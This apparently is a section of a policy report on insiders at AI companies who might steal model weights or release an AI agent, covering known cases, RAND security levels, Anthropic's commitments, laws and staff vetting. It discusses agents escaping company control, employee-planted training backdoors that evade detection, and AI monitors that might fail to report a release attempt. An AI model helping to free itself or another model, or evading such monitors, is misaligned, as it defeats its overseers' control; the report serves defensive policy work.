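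Kokotajlo's decision shows that an AI company employee may give up a lot of money for a belief, which weakens the argument that good salaries will keep insiders from acting on their convictions. But he did so to speak freely under his own name, whereas a person planning a theft needs secrecy.

Some employees have broken company rules by sharing information with outsiders, or been accused of it by their employers. Lemoine shared his conversations with LaMDA, and OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he shared a planning document about safety with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI has disputed parts of his account. Neither man is accused of taking a model.

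The open letter is good evidence about employees who fear AI. More than 1,100 people with some version of that fear chose to petition a government. Among the convictions that could lead to a release, the closest to theirs is the wish to shock the public into taking the danger seriously. In McCauley and Moskalenko's comparison of radicals, non-violence and political protest also went together.

The letter is much weaker evidence about successionists, who have no obvious reason to ask for a slower pace, or about people who want to free AI systems. Those two groups also have fewer respectable ways to object. A researcher worried about safety can find colleagues, charities, journalists and legislators who share the concern, but Lemoine lost his job after speaking up for a chatbot, and Druggan left xAI after posting his opinions. An employee who believes a model is suffering might conclude that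 speaking openly does not work. Anthropic's promise to interview its models before retiring them gives such a person at least something to appeal to.

If governments ignored the letter and the signers came to think a catastrophe was near, a few of them might look for stronger methods. But people whose lawful protest fails usually give up or try again, and no public evidence suggests that any signer has considered a crime.

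### What the record can prove

The known cases include no deliberate release. How strongly this suggests that the risk is tiny depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a release.

Suppose some employees have secretly copied a model's weights, and each theft has the same independent chance of becoming public. If companies notice half of such thefts and disclose half of those they notice, that chance is 25 per cent. Three thefts would then all stay hidden 42 per cent of the time, and it would take 11 for the chance of hearing about none of them to fall below 5 per cent. If each theft had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, it would take only two. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones.

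The known cases suggest that copying is harder to notice than tampering with a product. Users noticed Grok's strange replies within hours, but Google didn't question Ding until about 19 months after he began copying files. OpenAI's team found the recorder about two days after somebody installed it. But if prosecutors are right about the recordings on the engineer's computer, he had been recording at the office for most of September.

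Tampering with training may be the hardest act to notice. Reese and colleagues found that checking a model's weights for statistical oddities, one way to look for backdoors, works much less well on large models. A second method, which works backwards to find the trigger, was probably the most successful in their tests but takes a lot of computing. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts from their data. A company that discovered a weakness planted by an employee might therefore think it had arisen by accident.

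Companies also have reason to stay quiet about thefts they notice, since disclosure could alarm customers, investors and regulators. American prosecutors have prioritized cases with links to foreign governments, so court records probably overstate the share of insiders with such links.

An insider who published weights because they think models should belong to everyone would make the leak public by doing so. One who released an agent to free it would have a reason to keep silent to protect it, but a capable agent that was hacking machines or earning money would probably attract attention eventually. The absence of any known release is therefore better evidence that nobody has successfully released a capable agent than that nobody has tried, since a failed attempt might look like ordinary spam or malware.

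The record is also short. ChaosGPT could not keep itself running in 2023, so an insider who thought about releasing a model then would have had little reason to risk prison for it. If the newest models are the first that might survive outside a company, employees have had a serious opportunity to release one for perhaps a year or two. The lack of incidents before that is very weak evidence of what they would do with such an opportunity.

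## How companies and governments guard against insiders

Nobody knows how often AI staff would try to release a model, so companies have to choose their defences without knowing the size of the risk. They can still specify whom those defences would stop. Much of the public debate about this uses a scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a company's security by the most capable attacker it would probably stop. For the top level, RAND claims only that a company could plausibly say it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

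*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to know-how. The table lists RAND's five kinds of attacker and the main staff rules the extension would add for each. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Attacker's resources | Added rules for staff who hold know-how |
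|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Almost none |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security training, sharing only with those who need to know, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's own access | Insider-threat programme, screening of new hires, no personal devices for research |
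| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Two people present for the most sensitive access, strict travel rules, review of publications |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work, perhaps living on site |

RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates at security level 3 because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. The defences only partly overlap, so a company could be near level 3 against hackers but well short of it against its own engineers. An employee planted by a foreign state is harder to guard against, and even the clearances at level 5 are an imperfect defence.

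Insider-threat programmes become essential at level 3. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these programmes include software that flags unusual behaviour on company systems, spot checks on whether staff follow security rules, and careful procedures when someone leaves. In 2024, RAND had already listed insider-threat programmes among its urgent recommendations, along with reducing the number of people who can access the weights. It thought companies could carry out most of these recommendations within about a year, but thought none had yet done so comprehensively.

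### Dividing what people know

The 2024 report mapped 38 ways to steal weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The extension adds six that apply particularly to know-how, such as reading over someone's shoulder or hiring a former employee, for a total of 44. The experts the extension's researchers consulted worried most about people, including staff who reveal something in a conversation or a conference talk.

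The main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing sensitive work so that each person knows only the part they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company names each compartment, lists its members and enforces the list with software. At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, so that no single insider should be able to collect all of the company's methods. At level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward in AI research because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

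Levels 4 and 5 would also change researchers' lives outside work. Staff at level 4 would have to report relationships and follow a social media policy, and could work remotely only from approved places. They would also have to take holidays, partly because a colleague covering for them may notice something odd. The experts mostly agreed on how effective and how burdensome such rules would be, but disagreed about whether protecting the know-how was worth the burden.

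For a company mainly worried about a deliberate release, many of these burdens may be unnecessary, because the releaser needs the weights, which are easier to lock up than know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The strictest rules would then fall mainly on the few people who handle the weights.

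*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what level 5 might require of those few. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies and wants level 5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft standard, a company would rate the sensitivity of every job on a five-step scale, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Custodians and their referees would be interviewed, and the company would screen custodians again every 13 months. Only custodians could enter the rooms containing protected systems without an escort, and two would always have to be present.

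The draft also calls for a company to suspend someone's access when warning signs appear, which the US Army failed to do with Chelsea Manning.

However, the draft describes private vetting as inherently limited. A company can ask applicants to fill in a form like the US government's security clearance form, but it can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. The task force has not decided whether level 5 is possible without government help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* concludes that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk.

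### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's policies show how a company can strengthen its controls on insiders while promising less about what those controls will achieve. In October 2024 the company described the security it planned for models at ASL-3, the third level of its own scale. Nobody would have permanent access to the model weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. Researchers would get tools that did not expose the weights, and the company would regularly sweep its offices for listening devices. OpenAI found a hidden recorder in such a sweep.

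In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the promise attached to its ASL-3 standard. The promise already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic may have kept every control it had planned, but it no longer promised that those controls would be enough against these people.

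An engineer who works on the systems that hold the weights would probably count as a sophisticated insider. If so, the promise left out the employees most able to release a model. Anthropic was candid about a real limit, since RAND's account suggests that defending against such people is expensive. But a reader who saw only that Anthropic had met its ASL-3 standard might have thought the weights were safe from its own staff.

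Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, separating what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most ambitious statement on insiders in *Version 3.4* (2026) applies once AI can do most AI research. Developers should then be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO".

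That is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a better argument for continuing to train models than for delaying controls on staff, which a company can introduce whatever its competitors do. Those controls take time and money, though, so competition can still lead companies to delay them.

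The company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. It describes such plans as public goals rather than hard commitments. If the plan works, it would also help guard against an employee who starts an agent on the company's own computers.

Someone trying to free a model might also be monitored by a copy of that model or a closely related one. The company would need good evidence that the monitoring model would report the attempt, and people would still have to check some of the records.

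### Laws and federal help

Company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders, but lets them choose the level of protection. Anthropic covers SB 53 in separate documents, so its scaling policy does not contain all its legal commitments.

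The EU's voluntary code of practice, also from 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to count insiders among the attackers they defend against and to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights.

The federal government has offered AI companies help rather than imposing rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These may include help with vetting staff, joint exercises in which experts play the attacker, and better security for data centres.

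A week later, the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's two most advanced models cut off the company's foreign employees' access to them. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US companies from frontier models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so that ban would remove much of the workforce, and it would do little to stop an American engineer who wanted to release a model.

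Just Security proposes vetting employees according to what they are able to do. Most would need only basic checks. People who use unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. This is similar to the task force's five sensitivity levels. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for vetting designed for AI staff, but the experts consulted for it did not rank this among the ten most important measures.

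California law complicates background checks for companies based there. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a suspected spy what it knows. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. But an innocent researcher who lost access that way might never learn why and would struggle to contest the decision.

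### What pathogen laboratories did after Ivins

American officials faced a similar choice in 2008, after the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. They asked whether every laboratory that handled the most dangerous pathogens should adopt a personnel reliability programme, which makes continuing checks on people trusted with dangerous materials. The military and the nuclear weapons programme already used them. The checks can include medical and psychological examinations, drug tests, credit checks and lie detector tests.

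At the time, anyone who wanted access to those pathogens had to pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Of 31,349 applicants, 192 (0.6 per cent) had failed, and 22 of those won their appeals. The check would probably not have stopped Ivins before the letters, because the police had never caught him for his burglaries and voluntary psychiatric treatment did not disqualify anyone.

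In May 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, rejected a national reliability programme. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), gives three main reasons: Congress and the regulators had tightened the rules since 2001, there was little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous people, and a burdensome programme might drive good scientists out of the field or abroad. Such a programme might also isolate the scientists who stayed, which could make an insider attack more likely.

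The board also thought that rules designed for nuclear material were a poor fit for pathogens. Most pathogens exist in nature, and no inventory can be complete because they grow. Most of the research was unclassified, and universities did much of it. These points apply much less to AI companies. Frontier weights do not occur in nature, a company can count the copies, and the work is already secret for commercial reasons. AI companies resemble university laboratories mainly in their culture and in competing for researchers who could easily work elsewhere.

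The National Research Council's review *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains why screening for rare threats works badly, using an example from an earlier study of lie detectors. In the example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies. A test with an accuracy score of 0.90, sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. If the examiners set it to fail only about 40 loyal employees, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

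The committee found no psychological test that solved this problem, and it cited research showing that mental illness is no more common among terrorists than in the general population. It had more confidence in colleagues, because most people who plan an attack show signs beforehand. One of its examples was a committee of the American airline pilots' union that takes reports from pilots about colleagues who seem unfit to fly. The volunteers who run it talk to the reported pilot in confidence, keep no written records, and never represent the pilot to management.

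New rules in October 2012 required laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens to write down how they would decide who got access, but added no compulsory screening or monitoring. Culp called the overall response "cosmetic". The regulators had also dropped a proposal to require appropriate training for the official responsible for compliance.

Culp's best argument is that the two reviews held the alternatives to different standards. They required evidence that drug tests and psychological assessments worked, but gave little evidence for the "culture of responsibility" they preferred. There was also hardly any evidence that strict rules would drive scientists away. Microbiologists at the US Army already took random drug tests, and those at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory had annual psychological assessments. Staff in the nuclear weapons complex widely accepted even more intrusive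 monitoring, according to a defence advisory board.

Culp also thought the reviews gave too much weight to the risk of suspecting innocent scientists when the alternative might be thousands of deaths. This is persuasive if the tests catch dangerous people, but if they mostly miss them, as the lie-detector example suggests, they harm innocent people and do little to protect the public. Culp's stronger suggestions are therefore those that don't depend on judging people's intentions, such as the rule requiring two people to be present, which a microbiologist had urged regulators to adopt. That rule would have made it much harder for Ivins, or whoever sent the letters, to work alone at night.

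### The case for asking staff what they believe

An AI company could try to keep people who want to free AI, or who think it should replace humanity, away from its most capable models. The AI Frontiers essay points in that direction by calling for government to block some insiders' influence. There is some case for this. A bank would hesitate to give its vault keys to somebody who thought bank robbery was justified, and the Army's failure to act on the Fort Hood psychiatrist's opinions looks terrible in hindsight.

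Supporters can also point out that governments judge whether people are fit to handle pathogens or secrets, and that nobody has a right to be a custodian of model weights. A company could refuse someone that role without dismissing them, so a mistake would harm an innocent employee much less.

The comparison with pathogen laboratories has limits. Their checks deal mainly with records and conduct, such as convictions, drug use and involvement with terrorist groups, and do not cover scientists' views on the moral standing of microbes. The closest parallel in government vetting is whether someone prefers another country to their own, which concerns loyalty to a rival that could use the secrets. The belief that AI may deserve rights involves no such rival, and someone who holds it may be entirely loyal to the company.

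Most people with radical beliefs never act on them, and the few who would act have the most reason to lie. In the earlier example of 75 believers among 1,500 staff with access to the weights, suppose that one of the 75 would act. If 80 per cent of the harmless believers answer a questionnaire honestly, the company removes about 59 of them. If the dangerous one has only a 20 per cent chance of answering honestly, the company will probably still employ that person. These figures are invented, but the dangerous person is surely less likely than the others to answer honestly.

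Screening would also leave the company knowing less about what its staff believe. Some staff may already be keeping quiet about such views after Michael Druggan's departure from xAI. A formal test would give others a reason to keep quiet too, and their friends would then be less likely to notice a change in their views. The test would also miss people whose convictions develop on the job.

Testing employees' beliefs would also work against protections for whistleblowers. A company looking for people who might stage an incident to frighten the public would look first at the employees most worried about safety. Managers who disliked the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development could describe its signers as security risks. Some of these employees may one day need to report something the company would rather hide. RAND's extended scale includes whistleblower protection from level 2, and SB 53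 protects some staff who report serious dangers.

The law might not allow companies to dismiss people for their beliefs about AI. American employers may not discriminate on grounds of religion, and Blake Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion about LaMDA as a priest. California also forbids employers to control their staff's political activities. It isn't clear how a court would classify a belief that AI systems are persons, or that they should succeed us, but a company that dismissed people for such beliefs could be sued.

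A company can respond to warning signs from an employee without judging their philosophy. An employee who says that AI systems may suffer is expressing an opinion that Anthropic itself does not rule out. But if an employee tells colleagues that they would copy a model to save it, or asks for access to weights that their work does not require, the company has a reason to suspend their access while it investigates.

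A company could also ask would-be custodians whether they could go on protecting a model they thought the company was mistreating, and where they would take their objection. People can lie about this too, but an honest person with doubts could turn the role down without losing their job, and everyone else would learn that there was somewhere to object. Anthropic already has an internal channel for staff to report breaches of its scaling policy, with protection from retaliation. A similar channel for complaints about the treatment of models would cost little and might have helped someone like Lemoine.

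### Rules that ignore belief

Limiting access works even if employees lie about their views. If a company cuts the number of people who can reach its model weights by two-thirds, without regard to their opinions, it has a two-in-three chance of removing access from the one who would release them. The questionnaire in the example above has a one-in-five chance of identifying that person. The company does not have to dismiss anyone, and limiting access also protects against spies and thieves, whom a questionnaire about AI would not catch.

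Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action can reduce the risk further. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to release them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 2 per cent. If two of the 20 must approve every copy, and their willingness is independent, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.02 per cent, or about 100 times lower.

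The real improvement would be smaller, because people choose their friends and influence each other. If each willing insider had a one-in-ten chance of finding a willing partner, the risk would fall only to about 0.2 per cent. The second person also has to examine the request rather than approve it out of politeness. Even so, an insider who needs a partner has to approach somebody who may refuse and report the plan, and that is probably a stronger deterrent than any question at a job interview.

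Such rules can't remove all the risk, since researchers have to use models to study them. Heavy restrictions can also cause resentment. The National Research Council repeated a warning from specialists that intrusive screening might help create the disgruntled employees it was meant to exclude, though the council found no clear evidence of this. The level 4 rules on publications and social media could also discourage staff from expressing their opinions, even if unintentionally.

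A two-person rule is weakest against senior leaders, because the second person may work for the first. An engineer whose chief executive asks for a copy of the weights needs to be able to refuse, and to report the request to someone the chief executive can't fire.
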